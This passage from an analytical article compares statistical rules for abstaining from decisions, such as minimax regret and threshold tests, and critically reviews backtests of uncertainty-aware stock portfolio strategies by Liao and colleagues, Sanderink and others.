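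The formula agrees well with Manski and Aleksey Tetenov's calculation for medical trials. With 145 patients per treatment, choosing the treatment with the better results had a maximum regret of 0.01 in the probability of success, compared with 0.05 for choosing by a hypothesis test at the 5% level.

Computing regret only over a confidence interval does not restore abstention, as the earlier portfolio example showed. Andrews and Chen find the same for a yes-or-no choice with a standard two-sided interval, where the confidence level affects the certificate but not the choice. At 95% confidence, the investor in the running example can say her regret is at most 0.18% per dollar. In the language-model comparison where the methods disagreed, certifying regret instead of quality switched the recommendation from Mimo 2.5 back to GLM 5.3.

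With many policies, choosing the one with the highest estimate does not always minimise regret. Chernozhukov and colleagues prove an upper bound on the regret of that choice that grows with the largest standard error among the policies. With a large enough penalty k, the bound depends instead on the precision of the best policy's estimate. The penalty therefore helps most when the best policy is estimated precisely and has many noisy competitors. If the best policy is the noisiest, the penalty does not improve the bound's order of magnitude.

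### When a high threshold makes sense

A user can also work out from the regret formulas what a threshold implies about her priorities. If she counts the harm from acting wrongly K times as heavily as the gains lost by failing to act, the best threshold makes K times the largest regret from acting wrongly equal to the largest regret from failing to act. *Statistical treatment choice based on asymmetric minimax regret criteria* (2012) develops criteria of this kind.

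| Threshold in standard errors | One-sided test level | Largest regret from failing to act | Largest regret from acting | Implied weight K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.17 | 0.17 | 1 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.51 | 0.033 | 15 |
| 1.645 | 5% | 0.84 | 0.008 | 102 |
| 1.96 | 2.5% | 1.03 | 0.004 | 280 |

Someone who insists on a one-sided 5% test behaves as if a dollar lost by acting mattered about 100 times as much as a dollar missed by abstaining. Few investors would weigh the two that way for a stock they can sell next month. A rule can also allow partial action. *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* (2022) minimises average squared regret, which leads a planner to treat a fraction of the population that reflects the strength of the evidence. An investor could likewise buy less when the evidence is weaker.

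A large K is easier to defend when the harm is irreversible. A surgeon cannot put back an organ, and a fund that borrows heavily may not survive to benefit from its later forecasts. Waiting is most useful if better evidence will arrive soon. The prospect of better evidence is a poor reason to abstain from stocks, because making forecasts much more precise would take decades of extra data. Delay can also cause irreversible harm, for instance if a tumour is growing.

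The default also has to be safe. Andrews and Chen's limit of C + α(1 − C) assumes the user knows the loss from the default, which is reasonable for a risk-free asset. But a well-understood default can still be bad. In Manski's example, doctors know exactly what the standard cancer treatment achieves, which is why they should be quick to try something else.

Delegation gives a different reason for a strict test, because the people who supply the evidence may profit from a favourable decision. In a 2012 talk, Tetenov, in *Statistical hypothesis testing and private information*, justified one-sided tests for cases where the proponent of an innovation benefits from approval even if the innovation is harmful, knows more about its quality than the regulator does, and has to pay for the trial. A company with a worthless drug will not pay for a trial if

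α × value of approval < cost of the trial

If a trial costs $50 million and approval is worth $1 billion, any α below 5% deters a company that knows its drug doesn't work. The threshold must be stricter for trading models because they cost much less to test. If testing a model on past returns costs $1,000 and a contract is worth $1 million, the buyer would need α below 0.1%, or a threshold of about 3.1 standard errors. This also assumes that the seller reports every test. A seller who can try hundreds of models and show only the best one can pass a 5% test without any private knowledge, so the buyer should check the model on returns the seller has never seen.

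## How abstaining compared with point predictions in stock portfolios

Researchers can also test abstention on returns that the model has never seen. They can give the plug-in rule and an abstaining rule the same forecasts and compare the resulting portfolios, usually by two measures.

The Sharpe ratio is a portfolio's average excess return divided by the standard deviation of its returns, both per year. A portfolio that earns 10% a year above the risk-free rate with a standard deviation of 20% has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5. Halving every holding halves both numbers, so the ratio stays the same. The maximum drawdown is the largest percentage fall from a peak to a later low. It shrinks when an investor invests less, so a small drawdown may reflect good choices or just small positions.

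### Large American companies, 1983–2021

Liao and colleagues forecast monthly excess returns from 123 characteristics, using networks with hidden layers of 32, 16 and 8 neurons. They trained the first network on data from 1955 to 1972 and used the next ten years to choose its settings. They retrained every 12 months and tested the forecasts on returns from 1983 to 2021.

Each month they built portfolios from the 500, 750 or 1,000 largest companies with 20 years of past returns. The plug-in portfolio treated the forecasts as true averages. The worst-case portfolios charged each stock its half-width q for every dollar held, as described earlier, at confidence levels of 25%, 50% and 75%. For the main results, Liao and colleagues took the larger of the closed-form and bootstrap standard errors. The results for the 500 largest companies were:

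| Portfolio | Mean excess return | Standard deviation | Sharpe ratio | Maximum drawdown | Median share of stocks at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 30.4% | 26.3% | 1.15 | 68% | 0% |
| Worst case, 25% | 18.9% | 15.9% | 1.19 | 49% | 39% |
| Worst case, 50% | 10.7% | 8.7% | 1.24 | 27% | 71% |
| Worst case, 75% | 4.7% | 4.3% | 1.11 | 11% | 90% |
| Equal weights | 10.5% | 15.3% | 0.69 | 54% | 0% |

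At the 50% level, the mean return fell by almost two thirds because the investor held much less stock. To compare the two rules at equal risk, we can multiply all her holdings by about three, which brings the standard deviation back to 26.3%. The mean return is then 32.5%, against 30.4% for the plug-in portfolio. The worst-case rule would give this larger portfolio to an investor with about a third of the risk aversion, because its holdings are inversely proportional to risk aversion.

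Most of the improvement in drawdown also comes from investing less. If the plug-in investor had cut every holding to a third of its size, her maximum drawdown would have been roughly 30% instead of 68%, close to the worst-case portfolio's 27%.

Liao and colleagues add that even a mean-variance investor can often achieve higher utility with the worst-case portfolios. If the portfolios aren't rescaled, this depends on her risk aversion. At the paper's value of 1, the plug-in portfolio is worth 26.9% a year to her and the 50% portfolio only 10.4%. She would prefer the 50% portfolio only if her risk aversion were above about 6.4.

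The gains were larger with 1,000 stocks, and they depended on which standard error the rule used. The table gives all the Sharpe ratios.

| Stocks | Standard error | Plug-in | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Larger of the two | 1.15 | 1.19 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| 500 | Closed-form | 1.15 | 1.17 | 1.22 | 1.06 |
| 500 | Bootstrap | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.10 | 1.02 |
| 750 | Larger of the two | 1.07 | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.82 |
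| 750 | Closed-form | 1.07 | 1.11 | 1.07 | 0.80 |
| 750 | Bootstrap | 1.07 | 1.14 | 1.10 | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | Larger of the two | 1.16 | 1.38 | 1.46 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | Closed-form | 1.16 | 1.29 | 1.32 | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | Bootstrap | 1.16 | 1.30 | 1.34 | 1.15 |

With 1,000 stocks and the larger standard error, the 50% portfolio would have earned about 43% a year at the same risk as the plug-in portfolio, which earned 34%. With 500 stocks and bootstrap standard errors alone, abstaining did not improve performance at any confidence level.

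The Sharpe ratio for 1,000 stocks at the 75% level is low, at 0.95, mostly because of one very good month in which the portfolio gained 39%. That month accounts for nearly half the variance of the portfolio's returns over 39 years. Without it, the Sharpe ratio would be about 1.14, level with the plug-in portfolio's. The less cautious 25% and 50% portfolios never gained more than 29% in a month. The 75% rule had probably dropped stocks that hedged a large position, which can happen because the rule ignores correlations between forecast errors.

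### How much could be luck

*Performance Estimation with the Sharpe Ratio* likens the Sharpe ratio to a t-statistic, and like any estimate it has a standard error. If monthly returns are independent and normal, the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio S measured over Y years is approximately

SE = √((1 + S²/24) / Y)

A ratio of 1.15 over 39 years has a standard error of 0.16, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.83 to 1.47. All the worst-case portfolios in the table have ratios inside that range, except two at the 75% level.

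That comparison is too harsh on the worst-case rule, because the two portfolios share much of their luck. If their returns have a correlation of r, the standard error of the difference between their Sharpe ratios is about

√((2(1 − r) + (S₁² + S₂² − 2r²S₁S₂)/24) / Y)

Liao and colleagues do not report the correlations, so the next table uses two plausible values. Its last two rows come from their test of a fund that only buys stocks, described below.

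| Comparison | Difference in Sharpe ratio | Standard error if r = 0.7 | Standard error if r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 stocks, 50% level | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 stocks, 50% level | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Buying only, 100 stocks, all companies | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Buying only, 100 stocks, larger companies | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.07 |

The gain for 500 stocks could easily be due to chance. Even with a correlation of 0.9, a difference of 0.09 would need about 110 years of returns to reach two standard errors.

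The gain for 1,000 stocks is between 2.3 and 3.9 standard errors, but this is weaker evidence than it would be for a single comparison, because the gain is the largest of the nine differences in the main results. A Bonferroni correction for nine comparisons requires about 2.8 standard errors, which this gain reaches only if the correlation is roughly 0.8 or more. Real returns also have heavy tails and volatile periods, so the true standard errors may be somewhat larger.

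The pattern across confidence levels is a little more informative than any single difference. At the 25% level, the worst-case portfolio did better than the plug-in portfolio in eight of nine comparisons and tied in the other, but at the 75% level it did worse in all nine. However, the nine comparisons use overlapping stocks, the same years and the same forecasts, so they provide much less evidence than nine independent tests would.

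### A fund that only buys

Liao and colleagues also tested the buy-only fund described earlier, which invests equally in the K stocks with the highest forecasts among those that pass the false discovery rate test. One comparison fund buys the K stocks with the highest forecasts, without any test. Another tests each stock's average past return instead of using the network's intervals, then buys the K stocks with the highest forecasts among those that pass. The table gives the funds' Sharpe ratios, where "larger" companies are those above the bottom quarter by market value.

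| Companies | K | Test on the forecast | Highest forecasts | Test on past returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 1.51 | 1.37 | 1.15 |
| All | 500 | 1.40 | 1.17 | 1.14 |
| Larger | 100 | 1.09 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Larger | 500 | 1.10 | 0.93 | 0.97 |

The fund using the network's intervals had the highest ratio in every row. Funds that only buy stocks all rise and fall with the market, so their returns probably have a correlation of 0.9 or more. At that correlation, the gain of 0.28 for 100 larger companies is nearly four standard errors, so it is stronger evidence than the gain for the 500-stock portfolios.

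The test on past returns also beat the plain ranking among larger companies, by 0.11 for K = 100. Some of the benefit may therefore come from avoiding very volatile stocks, which a researcher could do without a confidence interval for the network. Consistent with this, testing the forecasts cut the standard deviation of the fund's returns from 33% to 27% but raised the mean only from 26.9% to 29.2%.

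Liao and colleagues also measured alpha, the average return that remains after a regression on known sources of return. They state that their fund had a higher alpha than the plain ranking in all cases, but their results contain one exception. For 100 larger companies, after allowing for six factors including momentum, the fund's alpha was 1.75% a month and the plain ranking's was 1.76%. With K = 500, the fund's alpha was higher, at 1.27% compared with 0.93%.

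K was sometimes only an upper limit on the number of stocks held. Among larger companies, the 200-stock and 500-stock funds had the same best month, a gain of 41.15%, and the same worst month, a loss of 28.83%. Almost certainly, no more than 200 stocks passed the test in those months, so both funds bought all of them. The funds therefore abstain from individual stocks but keep their money in the market, whereas the worst-case investor can move into the risk-free asset.

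### Trading costs

The published returns do not deduct trading costs, which matters most for the funds that could buy any company. The 100-stock fund's mean return was 67% a year, and it doubled in value in its best month. Much of that return came from very small companies, whose shares are expensive to trade in quantity. Excluding the smallest quarter of companies reduced the mean to 29%.

Trading and borrowing costs could also change the comparison between the rules. At equal risk, the 50% portfolio of 500 stocks earned 2.2 percentage points a year more than the plug-in portfolio. If trading costs 0.1% of each dollar traded, that advantage disappears once the worst-case investor trades $1.80 a month more than the plug-in investor for each dollar of her wealth. But she might trade less than the plug-in investor, because she does not trade when a forecast changes slightly within the no-action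 range. An investor who sells short must also pay to borrow shares, and Liao and colleagues cite evidence that these fees make many known strategies unprofitable.

### Precise forecasts and uncertain ones

Allena used standard errors to improve the usual high-low portfolio, which buys the tenth of stocks with the highest forecasts and sells short the tenth with the lowest. His "Confident-HL" version also sorts stocks by the precision of their forecasts. The rationale, according to HPE Data Science Institute's *Machine Learning Models for Return Forecasts*, is that the width of a forecast's confidence interval helps to predict its squared error. The institute's summary describes the strategy as more effective than ordinary high-low portfolios but gives no figures, so it doesn't show how large the improvement is.

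Allena's thesis also extends a standard test for comparing forecasts so that it can compare the returns and Sharpe ratios of two strategies. Applying such a test to Liao and colleagues' monthly returns would replace the guesses about correlation above.

Ghysels and colleagues use a rule that adjusts holdings smoothly and never abstains. They report a 33% gain in wealth for a mean-variance investor between 1996 and 2019, or about 1.2% a year over 24 years.

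Liu, Tao and Yuan (2026), in *Uncertainty-Adjusted Sorting for Asset Pricing with Machine Learning*, rank stocks by the ends of an interval built from past errors instead of by the point forecast. They found that this improved portfolios across several families of machine-learning models. Sanderink (2026), in *When Alpha Breaks*, tried the method on a small set of stocks and found no benefit. An important difference is that Liu and colleagues forecast returns, while Sanderink's model only ranks stocks.

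Sanderink's version of the sorting rule buys the stocks with the highest values of

score + λ × uncertainty

and sells short those with the lowest values of score − λ × uncertainty. An uncertain stock is thus more likely to enter the portfolio, on either side, which is the opposite of the worst-case rule. When Sanderink chose λ on the development data, the best value was only 0.05, so the adjustment hardly changed the ranking. The result is evidence against rewarding uncertainty in this dataset, and it has little bearing on abstention.

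### When uncertainty rises with the signal

Sanderink's own strategy uses the ranking of AI-linked stocks described earlier, with data from February 2016 to February 2025. It buys the top ten of up to 100 stocks and shorts the bottom ten, and the test deducts a trading cost of 0.1% per rebalancing. A second model predicts how far each stock's actual rank will be from its forecast rank, and Sanderink uses that prediction, minus a floor, as the measure of uncertainty.

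On a typical day, this uncertainty had a rank correlation of 0.616 with signal strength, the absolute value of the stock's score. The correlation was positive on more than 90% of the 1,865 days. Sanderink attributes it to the fact that a stock forecast to finish at the 95th percentile can miss by up to 95 points, while one forecast to finish in the middle can miss by no more than 50.

A simple calculation shows how strong this effect is. Let u be the forecast rank as a fraction between 0 and 1, and suppose the ranking is worthless, so that the actual rank is equally likely to be anywhere. The average miss is then

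(u² + (1 − u)²) / 2

This is 25 points for a stock at the 50th percentile and 45 points for one at the 95th. By this measure, the strongest signals would therefore be the most uncertain, even if the model had equally little information about every stock.

Dividing each holding by its uncertainty then takes money away from the strongest signals. Sanderink reports that such sizing failed, but the evidence is inconsistent. One rule removes the part of uncertainty that the score explains, then gives less weight to stocks with more remaining uncertainty. In the paper's text, this rule has a Sharpe ratio of 0.810 over the whole period and −0.450 in the final 14 months, which Sanderink held out from development. In the paper's results table, what appears to be the same rule has ratios of 1.987 and 0.953, slightly better than the policy Sanderink recommends.

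Results for another ranking model support the original claim more clearly, since sizing by uncertainty lowered that model's Sharpe ratio from 0.622 to 0.430. The geometric argument is also sound, whichever figures are right. But the measured harm from inverse sizing is too unreliable to use as an estimate for other portfolios.

The recommended policy makes a smaller adjustment, cutting the weight of the most uncertain 15% of stocks by 30% and leaving the rest unchanged. This changed the Sharpe ratio from 1.886 to 1.877 over the whole period, and from 0.375 to 0.925 in the final 14 months. A Sharpe ratio measured over 14 months has a standard error of about 0.9. Even if the two portfolios' returns had a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.4, so the improvement in the final 14 months is weak evidence that the policy helps.

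In a July follow-up, Sanderink tested eight more ways of adjusting holdings by the width of conformal intervals and found no benefit from any of them. The best one raised the Sharpe ratio by 0.013, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.19 to 0.23.

### Staying out of the market altogether

Sanderink's policy also has a "gate" that stops all trading for the day when an index, based mainly on the ranking's recent success, falls below a threshold. The gate kept the strategy in cash on 47% of days. The ranking worked on 80% of the days when the gate was open, compared with 66% of all days.

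The gate nevertheless made the portfolio worse. Over the whole period, the full policy had a Sharpe ratio of 1.88, against 2.73 for the same ranking model without the gate or the other adjustments. In the final 14 months, the figures were 0.93 and 1.65. The maximum drawdown during the difficult months from March to July 2024 fell only from 7.4% to 6.7%.

Adding only the gate to the basic portfolio reduced its Sharpe ratio from 2.73 to 1.93. The skipped months must have been profitable on average. If they had averaged zero return, replacing them with cash would have left the portfolio's mean return unchanged and reduced its risk, which would have raised the Sharpe ratio.

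The gate missed these profits because it was often closed when the ranking worked. It excluded 36% of the good days. In 2018 the ranking did well, but the gate was closed on 62% of days. Sanderink still counts the year as a success because the average of the index stayed above the threshold. Success in ranking all the stocks also does not reliably predict profit from the twenty at the extremes.

An investor deciding whether to use the gate has to choose between the two strategies, so it makes sense to compare their Sharpe ratios directly. Sanderink warns against this because the gated strategy earns nothing while it is in cash. A better defence of the gate is that it insures against a kind of failure that was rare in these nine years. The follow-up presents the method for deciding when to trust a model as its main result and does not claim that the strategy will earn money elsewhere.

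### Abstaining without leaving the market

An investor can also abstain by switching to a portfolio that does not use the forecasts. *Safe Portfolio Learning from Untrusted Predictions* (MohammadpourAzari, Zarei and Fazli, 2026) describes a program that chooses between three portfolios. "Safe" stays fully invested, trades little and ignores the forecasts. "Follow" tilts the Safe portfolio towards the stocks that the forecasts favour, and "Reverse" tilts it away from them. The program uses past results to learn which tilt has been working, and shifts its money to Safe when the evidence for either tilt is too weak.

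In development on 24 stocks, a cautious version performed about as well as equal weights, with no advantage in return, while trading roughly a tenth as much. The researchers then fixed the Reverse direction before testing it on 82 other stocks, where it did worse than equal weights. Afterwards they tried Follow, which also did worse.

Both directions failed, which suggests that the forecasts were worth less than the cost of trading on them, although the underlying Safe portfolio may also have lagged behind equal weights. An abstaining rule can limit the losses from such forecasts but cannot make them profitable. Here, the protected account's wealth stayed within 0.159% of the Safe portfolio's throughout the test.

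That protection comes from a loss budget and does not require an accurate confidence interval. Before opening a position, the program sets aside enough of the budget to cover the position's worst possible result relative to Safe. It also limits the share of the account that the forecasts can influence. The protection holds even if the forecasts are useless, provided the assumed limit on each position's loss is right. The 0.159% figure comes from a controller that the researchers examined after seeing the holdout results, so it illustrates the mechanism but does not independently test it.

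These small studies deserve less weight than the tests on thousands of American stocks. Sanderink's two papers are single-author preprints about one group of related companies, and MohammadpourAzari and colleagues used 24 and 82 stocks. The studies are more useful for showing how an abstaining rule can fail than for estimating its returns.

### Why some rules gained and others lost

The method used to compute the intervals affects how much the rule abstains. In Liao and colleagues' test with 500 stocks, the 50% portfolio had a standard deviation of 13.1% with bootstrap standard errors and 9.2% with closed-form ones. This suggests that the bootstrap intervals were probably narrower, so the rule cut the holdings less. The earlier calculation suggested that ten epochs of retraining might be too few, which could explain the narrower intervals. The Sharpe ratios were 1.10 and 1.22, respectively.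 If the two portfolios' returns have a correlation of 0.9, that difference is only about 1.6 standard errors, too small to show which intervals are better.

We also don't know how much the intervals contributed beyond simple shrinkage. A lasso with the same penalty for every stock would also set many holdings to zero, and it might improve on the plug-in portfolio just as much. Liao and colleagues compare their portfolios with equal weights and with a minimum-variance portfolio, but not with an ordinary lasso. A fair test would choose the common penalty so that both portfolios hold the same number of stocks. If the varying half-widths still gave a better result, the gain would come from knowing which forecasts are uncertain.

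Even correct intervals can be useless for choosing among stocks if each forecast's standard error is proportional to the forecast itself. Suppose one market factor explains all differences in expected returns and causes all the forecast errors. Over 240 months of data, the market's return has a monthly standard deviation of 4.5% and an estimated premium of 0.6%. A stock with a market exposure of 1 then has a forecast of 0.6% and a standard error of 0.29%, while a stock with an exposure of 1.5 has a forecast of 0.9% and a standard error of 0.44%. Every stock with a positive exposure has the same t-statistic, 2.07, so a test would select all of them or none.

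The intervals help to separate stocks only when the ratio of forecast to standard error varies between them. It can vary because several factors drive returns, some stocks are mispriced, or the network was trained on few companies like the one it is evaluating. Before using any measure of uncertainty to set holdings, an analyst should check its correlation with the size of the forecast. If the correlation is high, dividing by uncertainty will cancel much of the signal, though this does not rule out abstaining.

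The results also depend on the threshold. The gains in Liao and colleagues' test came at confidence levels of 25% and 50%, which subtract only 0.32 and 0.67 standard errors from a positive forecast. At 75%, which subtracts 1.15, the Sharpe ratio was always lower than the plug-in portfolio's. They did not report portfolios at the conventional 95% level. The 50% level did best, but an investor has reason to be wary of copying it, since she would be choosing it after seeing the results. Sanderink's gate shows the drawback of a strict threshold more clearly, because the investor also misses the good forecasts on days when the gate is closed.

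All of these rules depend on a relation between characteristics and returns that is stable, or that changes slowly enough for retraining to keep up. In Sanderink's data, the average rank correlation between forecasts and returns fell from 0.072 in the development years to 0.010 from 2024 onwards. The uncertainty scores did not rise during the failure. The gate did react, but results were available only after 20 trading days. It stayed open in March 2024, when the ranking was already failing, and did not close fully until May.

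Liao and colleagues' long test favours a finding of stable results, because many of its 123 characteristics became known as predictors only after researchers had studied returns from the same years. An investor in 1983 could not have known which ones to use. Li, Yan and colleagues (2023) built strategies from large sets of signals that were available to investors at the time, and made significant profits, but much smaller ones than earlier studies had reported. A May 2026 preprint, summarized in CXO Advisory's *Reassessing Use of Machine Learning in Stock Portfolio Construction*, found that the gains from such models weakened after 2020 and came mainly from small, illiquid stocks, even before trading costs.

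Liao and colleagues acknowledge the problem and advise readers to compare the strategies with each other instead of relying on the level of returns. That removes some of the bias, since every strategy used the same characteristics, but hindsight may not help them all equally. With less reliable predictors, the plug-in rule would make more bad bets, so abstaining could help more than it did in the test. The intervals could also be too narrow because they do not account for the search that found the predictors, in which case the rule would abstain too rarely.
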